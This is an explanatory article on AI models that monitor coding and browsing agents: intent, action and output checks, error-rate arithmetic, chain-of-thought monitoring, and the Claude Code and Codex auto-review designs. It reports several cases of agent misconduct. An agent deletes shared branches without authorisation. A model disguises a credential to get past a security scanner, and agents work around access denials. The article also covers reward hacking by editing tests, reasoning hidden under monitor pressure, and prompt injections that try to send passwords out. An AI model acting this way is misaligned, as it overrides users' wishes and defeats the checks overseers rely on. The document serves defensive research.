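# Reasoning monitors for language models: checking intent, actions and outputs with a second model

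## What a second-stage monitor checks and how its errors are counted

A reasoning monitor is a second AI model that checks whether a first model's work breaks a set of rules. The first model is usually a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. ChatGPT and Claude each run on one. When developers connect a language model to tools, such as a shell for giving a computer commands, a browser or a payment system, it becomes an *agent*. An agent works through a task by proposing one action after another, and the software around it carries out each action. Each proposed action is a *tool call*, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, for example the shell and the command to run in it. Most recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and researchers call this the *chain of thought*. The messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results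 of a task make up its *trajectory*.

The *monitor* sees some or all of that trajectory, compares it with a *policy* (the written rules that apply to the agent's work) and allows, blocks or flags what it finds. A simple program can do this for simple rules, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that it is now common to use a language model, which reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists plain mistakes among the targets, along with unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies.

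Coding agents long relied on the user, rather than a monitor, to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic also hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's monitor stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers might have looked harder if they had been working on their own code. Still, the gap is large, and the decline over a session is what we would expect if testers stopped reading the prompts.

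### One request, three checks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* quotes an everyday case from an internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches." In the version-control system Git, a branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Developers keep some branches on their own machines and others on a server the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them.

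The agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorised, which Anthropic calls *overeager* behaviour. The request was vague, the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, and the deletion was destructive.

*Intent validation*, which checks whether the user actually authorised the action, fits this case best. The monitor receives the user's messages and the proposed tool call (and, in some designs, the chain of thought), then returns a verdict, often with a reason. "Clean up" plausibly covers deleting something, but the user never mentioned the shared branches, so the verdict should be no. Because the check runs before the command, the branches are not deleted, and the agent can ask which ones the user meant.

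An *action check* compares the tool call with the policy. The monitor receives the tool, its arguments, and enough context to work out what the command would do. For example, if the agent writes the deletions into a script and then runs it, the monitor has to judge the script's contents. The monitor then allows the call or blocks it, ideally naming the rule the call would break. A rule against mass deletion on shared servers would also have saved the branches, without the monitor having to guess what the user intended.

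The two checks agree in the branch case, but they can disagree. If the user had typed "delete every branch on the server older than a year", intent validation would pass the command, but the rule against mass deletion would still stop it. Anthropic has a similar category, called hard denies. The monitor should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do so must leave the automatic mode or run the command by hand. An action can also comply with policy but fail intent validation. Few policies forbid deleting one file in a project folder, but a user who asked for a summary of that file has not authorised its deletion. Systems often combine the checks in one pass. Anthropic's monitor, for example, goes through the block rules, then their exceptions, then the user's intent.

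An *output check* reads a model's finished answer, report or program, usually with the request that prompted it. It labels the output as complying with the policy or breaking it, and may name the category of violation. It can still prevent any harm that occurs only after somebody reads, publishes or runs the output. For example, it can hold back code with a security hole or a message that contains a password.

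An output check comes too late to save the branches, because the agent has already deleted them when it writes its closing report. The most it can do about the deletion is alert someone while a colleague still has a copy. It might also catch a false report. If the agent wrote that it had removed only local branches, a check with access to the tool calls could spot the contradiction. The line between action checks and output checks is a bit blurry for code, since a script is an output when the agent writes it and an action when the agent runs it.

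### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

*Blocking live failures with synchronous monitors* calls a monitor "blocking" if it runs before a proposed action and can stop it. The alternative is to let the agent work and read the record later. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes how AI companies do this with agents they use in-house. A monitor reads transcripts of finished actions and flags suspicious ones, and human reviewers then judge the flags and choose a response. The delay can be short. According to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, OpenAI's internal monitor sends its more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes.

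Whether 30 minutes is soon enough depends on the harm. *Blocking live failures with synchronous monitors* distinguishes the grace period between an action and the first damage from the speed at which damage then builds up. If an agent adds a backdoor (a hidden way in) to some code, a reviewer who finds it before anyone uses it has done as well as a blocking monitor would have. A leaked access key for a paid service costs money every hour, but someone can stop further losses at any time by disabling the key. The post uses *live failures* for cases where the damage is fast and hard to undo. Its main example is an agent that copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to the outside world, where nobody can get them back.

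The deleted branches fall in between. There is no grace period, but they may be easy to recover if a colleague has a recent copy. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, takes a different approach but reaches similar criteria. In its framework, it recommends stronger real-time controls as the stakes rise, as actions become harder to reverse, and as the agent gets wider access.

Blocking requires every action to wait for the monitor's verdict. The monitor also has to judge actions one by one, which takes more computation than reading a long trajectory in one go. Reading the whole trajectory may also be more accurate, since steps that look harmless individually can look harmful as a series.

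Developers also have to decide what happens after the monitor blocks an action. The agent can wait for a human, but this is practical only for a tiny fraction of actions. A weaker but more trusted model could supply a replacement action, though probably a worse one. The same agent could also try again, which is reasonable if it was overeager but much riskier if it is trying to cause harm. Anthropic uses a form of retry in which the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to the user.

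### False alarms, misses and rare events

A monitor can be wrong in two ways, and researchers score them separately. *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a test of how reliably language models spot misbehaviour, uses the first and third of these measures under the same names (*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026)):

- The miss rate is the number of harmful items the monitor lets through, divided by all harmful items. Many papers call it the false negative rate.
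- Recall is one minus the miss rate, so it is the share of harmful items that the monitor catches.
- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the number of harmless items the monitor flags, divided by all harmless items.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful.

Most monitors can trade misses against false alarms. If a monitor gives each item a safety score and raises an alarm below some cutoff, a higher cutoff catches more harm but, as *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes, also produces more false alarms. A miss rate alone is therefore of very little use, because a monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero.

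A monitor's precision depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of items that are harmful. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. It would flag 90 harmful actions and 999 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 8%.

| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
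| Harmless actions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

It catches 90 of the 100 harmful actions. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which makes 999 false alarms. Precision is 90 divided by 1,089, or about 8%, so eleven out of every twelve alarms are false. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

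When harm is this rare, better recall barely improves precision. Perfect recall would raise it from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

The same formula can be applied to published results. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that go beyond their instructions, tested a language-model judge that had 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false alarm rate. In the test set, where 8.1% of cases were bad, the judge's precision was about 60%. A guard that matched fixed patterns had 86% recall, but it also flagged 78% of the harmless cases, and its precision was 8.9%. *StepShield* treats 8.1% as a realistic base rate. If the true rate for some agent is one in a thousand, as in the table, the language-model judge's precision falls to under 2%.

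*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict an unethical action before an agent takes it, also computes precision at a base rate of 8%. That figure estimates how often *users* send malicious requests, and the paper uses it only as the closest available proxy for how often *models* misbehave. It is probably too high for a coding agent doing ordinary work. Even so, none of the models tested had both a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%, a standard the paper calls lenient.

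How much low precision hurts depends on who receives the alarms. If they go to people, someone has to investigate each one before dismissing it, and *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) starts from the work this creates. At five minutes each (an invented but plausible figure), the 1,089 alarms in the table would take 91 hours. If the alarms go back to the agent as refusals, low precision matters much less, because 1% of the harmless actions need a second try. Precision therefore matters most for a review queue, while a blocking monitor depends more on its false alarm rate.

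The meaning of that 1% also depends on whether false alarms are counted per step or per sequence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* counts a false alarm if the monitor flags any step of a safe sequence, which is a much stricter standard than counting each step separately. If errors were independent, a 1% false alarm rate per action would give a harmless task of 100 actions a 63% chance of at least one interruption. Two monitors with a 1% false alarm rate can therefore interrupt harmless tasks at very different rates.

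Miss rates have a different weakness, which is that real harmful actions are scarce. Anthropic could assemble only 52 real overeager actions for one of its tests, and its full monitor missed 17% of them, or about nine. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Developers get around the shortage by writing synthetic attacks, but the resulting miss rate measures only how often the monitor misses those attacks. Anthropic warns against reading its 7% miss rate on one such set as the miss rate on real traffic.

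### Four views of how a monitor should work

One camp wants the monitor to read the chain of thought, because a model that plans something harmful may write the plan down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes this case but acknowledges that some misbehaviour will go undetected. A second camp wants the monitor to judge only the user's request and the proposed action, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A third wants it to judge content against a written policy, often using a *guard model*, a model trained for that kind of labelling. A fourth prefers rules written in code, which do not rely on a model's judgement. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro, for example, forbid the most dangerous commands in their settings and let the model-based monitor decide within those limits (Vorwerck 2026, *Running auto mode in production*).

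As the Nuro example suggests, one system can combine several of these. But the views do conflict. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors restricted to actions and outputs did far worse than monitors that read the reasoning. Anthropic found that its monitor got worse at catching overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and the tool results. The two companies tested different material for different kinds of misbehaviour, so both results can be true. The disagreements come down to these questions:

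- Does a model's written reasoning still show what it intends to do?
- How should a monitor decide what a user has authorised, when the request is as loose as "clean up old branches"?
- Should one monitor cover every kind of harm, or should it specialise?
- When should the check run, and how much reasoning should the monitor spend on each item?
- How can an operator tune a monitor for one domain, such as a bank or a hospital?

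## The case for reading the model's reasoning

A coding agent that has to fix a bug may edit one of the tests that check the code. The test may have been wrong, and correcting it part of the job, or the agent may have failed to fix the bug and changed the test so that the broken program would pass. Researchers call the second case *reward hacking*, because the model gets the reward or the passing score without doing the work. The edit can look the same in both cases. A monitor that sees only the edit then has to guess which happened, but one that reads the chain of thought may find the agent's reason there.

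OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident that occurred while the company was using an unreleased model in-house on very long tasks. A security scanner blocked the model after detecting a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner and carried on. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but the model wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get round the scanner. It also admitted this in its comments to the user, so a monitor could have caught this case without the reasoning, though it can hardly count on such openness. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring it, the company added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session for the user to review.

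### Why the plan should be in the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives a reason to expect a model's plan to appear in its reasoning text. Nearly all the leading language models are transformers, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, a transformer passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack and forward to later tokens, and a result at the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. Reasoning with too many consecutive steps for the stack must therefore pass through the text.

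People can usually read a model's written reasoning, because models learn to write from human language. The most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying its own weights, probably require the model to plan in writing. If so, the plan must appear before the harm occurs, which gives a monitor a chance to prevent it.

Models often write out their reasoning even on easier tasks that don't require it. When developers grade only the final answer during training, they don't directly reward reasoning that looks acceptable, and the reasoning can be surprisingly frank. Models have written "Let's hack" before cheating. An agent that obeyed a prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in content the agent reads) wrote that it was transferring money because a website had told it to. This frankness is a weaker basis for monitoring than a task's need for written reasoning,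 because a model could stop being frank.

The argument from necessity also has a gap, which *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) illustrates with a hypothetical coding task. The task is hard, so the model has to reason about it at length, but cheating is easy because the model can hard-code the answers that the tests expect. It can decide to do this without writing out a plan, and its long chain of thought will be about solving the task honestly. Only a complicated cheat forces the model to write out its planning. The argument is therefore strong for elaborate sabotage but much weaker for quick shortcuts.

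### The founding experiment

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues tested the idea by having one model look for reward hacking in the work of a reasoning model acting as a coding agent (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). The monitor caught substantially more hacks when it read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions, according to Jarmak's 2026 review of how to evaluate and run such agents, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*.

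The monitor was also weaker than the model it was watching. That matters because a developer has no stronger model to oversee its newest one. If a monitor needed the same skill as the agent, the developer would have to trust the new model to check itself. Reading an agent's admission of a hack in its reasoning takes less skill than working out from the code alone that something is wrong. Jarmak cautions that the result holds for the models and hacks in the experiment and does not show that every weak model can oversee every strong one.

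Baker and colleagues then tested whether the monitor could help train the model not to cheat. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so the model lost reward when the monitor flagged a plan to cheat. Light pressure helped at first, and the model became more capable and better behaved. Under heavy pressure, the model kept cheating but its reasoning looked innocent. This can happen because a model avoids the penalty whether it stops cheating or only stops writing about it.

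The experiment did not establish how much pressure is safe. Jarmak concludes that developers should keep the verdict out of the reward, even though this gives up whatever benefit light pressure might bring. The advice extends to companies that never train a model. If a company's software reruns a task whenever the monitor flags a run, and keeps the first run that passes, it is still selecting for runs that get past the monitor. Choosing prompts because they produce few alarms has the same effect. Jarmak would rather send flagged runs to a person.

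A more recent test gives mixed evidence on how much reading the reasoning helps. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in coding environments that rewarded cheating. They then gave these versions tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the models could pass only by cheating. Three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) served as monitors, with or without access to the reasoning, at a false alarm rate of 2%.

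On one set of self-contained programming problems, all three monitors caught most of the cheating, except Haiku, the least capable, when it could not see the reasoning. Haiku then missed more of the cheating by versions that had earlier learned to follow a constitution, a document setting out how the model should behave. The stronger monitors could evidently see most of the cheating in the code itself. This fits the view that reasoning helps most when the monitor is weak or the cheat is hard to see, though the evidence comes from one small model and one set of problems. On a second set of tasks, drawn from larger software projects, all three monitors caught less of the cheating by the constitution-trained versions than by the original model after the same cheating-friendly training.

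Another experiment in the same paper better supports reading the reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. In the versions that had learned the constitution, the reasoning before 92% of the harmful answers argued that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% in the model that had never learned it. One model decided that a shiv was "just a small weapon." A monitor that looked for such arguments could show a developer that the model had considered the rule and found an excuse, which the harmful answer alone does not show.

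### Useful but fragile

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* appeared four months after the Baker experiment, with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. It recommends reading the model's reasoning as one of several layers of protection, and warns that ordinary development decisions could remove the opportunity to do so.

Training directly on the reasoning is the most obvious danger, and developers may do it for innocent reasons, such as making the text shorter or removing offensive language. Training a model to give answers that look good may also indirectly teach it to write reasoning that looks good, because the same weights produce both. Heavier reinforcement learning that rewards only results might let the text drift away from readable English. Some researchers are building models that can reason at length in their internal numbers, which would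 remove the need to write anything down.

The paper asks developers to measure how well monitors can read each new model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train or release. If readability drops during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. The paper makes no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users. Showing it would let more people spot problems, but it would also give companies a strong incentive to make the text presentable.

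It also distinguishes between a harmful plan in the reasoning, which is good evidence of a problem, and clean reasoning, which is poor evidence of safety, at least on tasks the model could do without writing out its reasoning. Such tasks may be becoming more common. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent models' ability to work without written reasoning is already casting doubt on the future of monitoring reasoning.

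### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

By March 2026 OpenAI was running a monitor of this kind on the coding agents its employees use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how it worked:

1. An employee's session with the agent ends. The monitor does not interrupt the work.
2. The monitor, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, reads the entire record: all messages, the chain of thought, the tool calls and their results. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules.
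3. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it gives any suspicious behaviour a category and a severity level.
4. People investigate the suspicious sessions. They do not see the rest, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they read.

Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories, covering more than 99.9% of the traffic. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden aim. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system.

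That is roughly seven moderate alerts a day, which a small team can handle. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the same traffic would have produced hundreds of thousands of alerts. A low number of alerts is good only if the monitor also misses few real problems.

One of the alerts involved an agent that got an "Access is denied" error. It tried several ways around the restriction, hiding suspicious content and breaking the work into smaller pieces that looked harmless, before settling on an approach that respected the rule. OpenAI found that the wording of its instructions had encouraged this behavior. Rewriting the instructions made such incidents rarer but did not eliminate them. The company had seen no sign of motives beyond finishing the task, such as self-preservation.

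The evidence on how often the monitor misses misbehaviour is weaker. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others that nobody had reported. This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because employees report what they happen to notice, and conspicuous misbehaviour is also easier for a monitor to catch. The number of reports matters too. If employees had reported 30 incidents (an invented number), a monitor that caught all 30 could still miss up to about 10% of incidents that conspicuous. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet measure the miss rate on real traffic with confidence. The monitor had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real work in several respects.

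These results also don't show how much the reasoning contributed, because the monitor read everything at once. The comparison by Baker and colleagues remains the better evidence on that point. By October, OpenAI was using a model-based reviewer as one layer of a larger system. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), that system starts with activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states.

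### Looking for mistakes instead of bad intent

A model can also make a mistake without bad intent, as the agent that deleted the shared branches did. Its reasoning might have shown that it took "old branches" to include those on the team's server and never considered the other reading. A monitor looking for signs of scheming would miss this, but one that checks the quality of the reasoning might catch it.

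Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built a monitor for that second job. They ask whether the reasoning stays faithful to the task, whether each step follows from what came before, and whether the process is heading towards an answer. From these three criteria they derive six types of error, all illustrated with one arithmetic problem in which someone sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total (72).

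| Error type | How the reasoning goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Takes "half as many in May" to mean twice as many, and gets 144 |
| Logical fallacy | Finds 24 for May, then argues that the total must halve too, and gets 24 |
| Calculation error | Adds 48 and 24 and gets 62 |
| Reasoning loop | Checks again and again that half of 48 is 24, and never finishes |
| Goal deviation | Wanders off into the history of the paper clip |
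| Premature conclusion | Answers 96 without any working |

The monitor reads the reasoning while the model is still writing it. The software cuts the text into steps, usually at blank lines, and sends the monitor each new step along with the problem and everything written so far. The monitor returns a verdict, an error type, a confidence score, a quotation of the faulty passage and a short explanation. If it finds an error, the software stops the model. The monitor is an ordinary language model with a detailed prompt that tells it to judge only the newest step and not to flag tentative remarks such as "maybe X is true", because stopping the model while it is exploring would do more harm than good.

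Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on 600 flawed chains of thought. Some contained the model's own mistakes, and others came from attacks designed to derail a model's reasoning. With Gemini 3 Flash as the monitor, the method found the first faulty step in 92% of them. Its lowest score for any error type was 77%, on logical fallacies. The best existing tool in the comparison, a model that scores steps of mathematical reasoning, found the first faulty step in 74%. Without the list of error types, Gemini's score fell to 59%, while that of Qwen3.5, an open model, fell only from 90% to 89%.

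The monitor wrongly flagged 2.1% of the correct reasoning chains in one test set and 5.8% in another. The paper's headline claim that about 98% of valid reasoning goes uninterrupted holds only for the first set.

The monitor did very well against attacks. One attack plants corrupted worked examples in the prompt. It made DeepSeek-V3.2 give the attacker's answer 89% of the time without the monitor and 0.5% of the time with it. Another attack traps a model in an endless loop, and the monitor cut one small model's average output from about 8,200 tokens to 52. Stopping a model does not give the user a correct answer, so something else still has to supply one.

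These tests used maths, logic, code-prediction and question-answering problems, in which a step is usually either right or wrong. The steps in an agent's work are often harder to judge, so the 92% probably wouldn't carry over unchanged. A monitor that checks for logical errors can also miss a plan to steal if the reasoning is sound, while one that checks for bad intent can miss an unintentional mistake, such as adding 48 and 24 incorrectly.

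Both need the raw reasoning text. Wang and colleagues limit their design to models whose raw reasoning the operator can see, such as open models that a company runs itself. Some commercial services return only a summary or the final answer. OpenAI can read its own models' reasoning, but an outside customer may be able to monitor only the actions and the output.

### Getting at the reasoning in practice

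Where the reasoning is available, reading it takes very little code. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrailing Bot Reasoning Content*, NeMo Guardrails, the company's library for putting checks around a language model, separates the reasoning from the answer and stores the reasoning in a variable called `bot_thinking`. A developer can use that variable in a rule in the library's own scripting language, in a Python function, or in the prompt for a second model.

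NVIDIA's simplest example is a rule that makes the system refuse to answer if the reasoning contains the word "confidential". The examples are meant for learning, not for production. This rule would be unreliable in production because it would also block a model that correctly reasons "this file is confidential, so I should not share it".

A second model can tell the difference, at least in principle. In NVIDIA's version, it receives the company's policy, the answer and the reasoning, and outputs yes or no on whether to block the answer. The prompt includes the reasoning only when it exists, so the check also works with models that provide none. But if a developer switches to a model that hides its reasoning, the check will look only at the answer without raising an error.

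## The case for judging only the request and the action

Some developers deliberately withhold the agent's reasoning from the monitor. Anthropic can read everything its own models write, but the monitor in Claude Code, which it calls "reasoning-blind by design", receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's reasoning, the agent's messages to the user, or the tool results.

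One reason to judge only the request and the action is that an agent's explanation can persuade a monitor to make a bad decision. An agent often justifies a risky command before proposing it, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved it earlier or that the files it is about to delete are its own. The agent may believe this and be wrong, and a monitor that reads the explanation can repeat the mistake. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting an agent's reasoning can change a model judge's verdict even when the agent's actions stay the same.

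Prompt injection is the other reason. Tool results include web pages and files that strangers may have written, and instructions planted in them could redirect the monitor as well as the agent. If the monitor never reads tool results, the attacker has no direct way to reach it. The monitor can often judge an action without them. In Anthropic's example, an agent reads a file containing an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and then tries to do so. The monitor has not read the file, but it can still detect that the user never asked the agent to send passwords to an outside address.

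The monitor also doesn't have to identify why the agent is doing something dangerous. It should block the action whether the agent is overeager, has misjudged what a command would affect, has been redirected by an injection, or is pursuing a goal of its own. This approach should work even against a model that has learned to keep signs of bad intent out of its reasoning, as the model in the Baker experiment did. However, a harmful plan made up of ordinary-looking steps would get through, so Anthropic regards reading the reasoning as a complement to its monitor.

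Google had announced a similar design for its Chrome browser a few months earlier. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second Gemini model that checks whether each action the browsing agent proposes serves the user's goal. This model receives only a description of the action, with no raw web content. Parker argues that the checker has less context than the agent but also "a simpler job". The post gives no figures on how well the checker performs.

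### Whether the agent's words help or hurt

When Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool results in the transcript, the monitor got worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic also tried giving it only the tool calls, without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict.

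That is a sensible explanation, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Anthropic published no figures, and the longer version added both the agent's messages and the tool results, so we can't tell which of them made the results worse.

*ToolRosetta* (2026) tested the effect of the agent's words separately by removing the thought an agent writes before a tool call. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which prompt injections try to redirect an agent, Claude as a monitor caught just as many bad steps without the thoughts, and its false alarm rate fell by 3.2 percentage points. The thoughts in that benchmark tend to repeat the injected instruction, which apparently made harmless steps look suspicious.

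Three other monitors got worse without the thought. The false alarm rate rose by 3.6 points for Llama, 5.0 for Nemotron and 11.9 for AgentDoG, and Llama also missed more. The benefit Anthropic found may therefore depend on its own model, so a developer who uses a different one should repeat the comparison.

A smaller experiment tested Gemini as a monitor on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which the user's request is itself malicious. Removing the thought lowered Gemini's recall by 4.4 points, but only when Gemini could not see the request. This suggests that, for Gemini at least, the request already contained whatever useful information the thought added, which supports showing a monitor the request and the action together.

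### How auto mode reaches a decision

Anthropic launched the monitor in March 2026 as part of Claude Code's *auto mode*, which replaces most of the prompts that ask a user to approve an action. The software first sorts the agent's actions, so that only some of them reach the monitor:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own settings allow.
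2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the monitor, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and the launch of further agents.

Users' own settings could have undermined this arrangement. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Nearly all of these users had a rule that allowed either every command or every program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. While auto mode is on, it suspends these broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run the project's tests.

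Before the monitor reads the transcript, the software removes the agent's messages, its descriptions of its own tool calls, and the tool results. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks up the jobs running on a shared cluster, picks the one with the closest name and tries to delete it. The monitor doesn't receive the lookup results, so it has no way to check whether the agent found that job or made up its number. It should block the deletion either way, because the user never named the job and it may belong to a colleague. But in other cases, the missing results could lead the monitor to block a correct deletion.

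Anthropic has since given the monitor a little more context. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the monitor now also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. Before a command that could wipe out unsaved changes, Claude Code itself checks for such changes and passes the result to the monitor. This seems a good compromise, since the monitor gets a relevant fact without relying on the agent's account. Apollo Research later tested the monitor with Anthropic. Its report, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), explains that a monitor needs enough context to decide well, but that more context means more exposure to injections, higher cost, longer delays and poorer performance on long transcripts.

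The monitor's prompt is a fixed template with slots for an operator's own rules. Under this template, the monitor must judge what a command would do, however the agent has packaged it, and must treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. A question such as "Can we fix this?" does not give the agent permission to start changing things.

The monitor then compares the action with a list of block rules. At launch there were more than twenty, in four groups:

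- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by switching off logging
- relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unknown source
- skipping a review or interfering with other people's work

By November 2026 the documentation listed more than forty. The exceptions are narrow. For example, the agent may install software packages that the project already lists and push its work to the branch it is using.

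When the monitor blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, which in most sessions is now just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". The name identifies the kind of action to avoid, but it may not be enough to show which part of a long command caused the problem.

Judging an action against the user's request gets harder when one agent hands part of its task to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions as if they came from a user, so anything in them looks authorised. Anthropic's monitor therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the monitor can still compare it with what the human asked for. It also reviews everything the second agent did before the results go back, in case an injection redirected that agent.

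### How often auto mode is wrong

The monitor works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking, and a slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both on three sets of actions:

| | False alarm rate on 10,000 real tool calls | Miss rate on 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
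| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage reduced the false alarms from about 850 to about 40, but it let through 39 more of the synthetic leaks and around five more of the overeager actions.

The real tool calls came from Anthropic staff, and people elsewhere may use Claude Code differently. The overeager actions also came from staff sessions, and each had either been refused by an employee at the time or flagged later. They are therefore realistic but scarce, so the 17% has a wide margin of error. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission.

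Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include at least one refusal, and takes this as evidence that the monitor is effective. This is weak evidence, because with a false alarm rate of 0.4% and independent errors, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

An outside test of auto mode produced far worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts for software-operations tasks. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open which things the agent could touch, how far the effects could spread, or how much risk was acceptable. Claude Code responded with 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

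Part of the problem was that the monitor never checked 37% of the 253 actions, because they were edits to files inside the project. Anthropic allows such edits without a check on the assumption that dangerous actions go through the shell. In the cleanup tasks, however, the expected command was sometimes unavailable, and the agents got the same effect by editing the files that record the system's state. The miss rate on those tasks was 93%.

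The monitor also did badly on the 160 actions it did check. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks its verdict was almost useless for telling whether the user had authorised an action.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so the 70% miss rate is not a good estimate for ordinary work. Anthropic has also changed the monitor since April. Still, people do make vague requests, and "clean up old branches" is similar to the test prompts. Auto mode appears to be good at recognising dangerous commands but much worse at working out what a vague request permits.

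A newer rule narrows the gap for edits inside the project. If an agent commits or pushes a change that would leak secrets when someone runs it, Anthropic's monitor is supposed to block the commit or push. The rule doesn't help when an edit takes effect as soon as the agent saves the file.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released its own version, called Auto-review, in April 2026 for its coding agent Codex. Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment enforced by the computer rather than by a model. There it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but has no network access. Auto-review checks only the agent's requests to go beyond these limits, which would otherwise require the user's approval.

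A separate agent then decides whether the action should run. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that the reviewing agent has no task to finish, whereas training pushes the main agent to finish the user's task, so it may treat a request for approval as an obstacle.

OpenAI's monitor receives more information than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it typically receives the user's messages, the updates the agent has shown the user, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action the agent wants to take. It can also run read-only commands to look things up, though it rarely does. Like Anthropic, OpenAI withholds the agent's hidden reasoning from the monitor, but it accepts the risks of showing the monitor the agent's messages and tool results.

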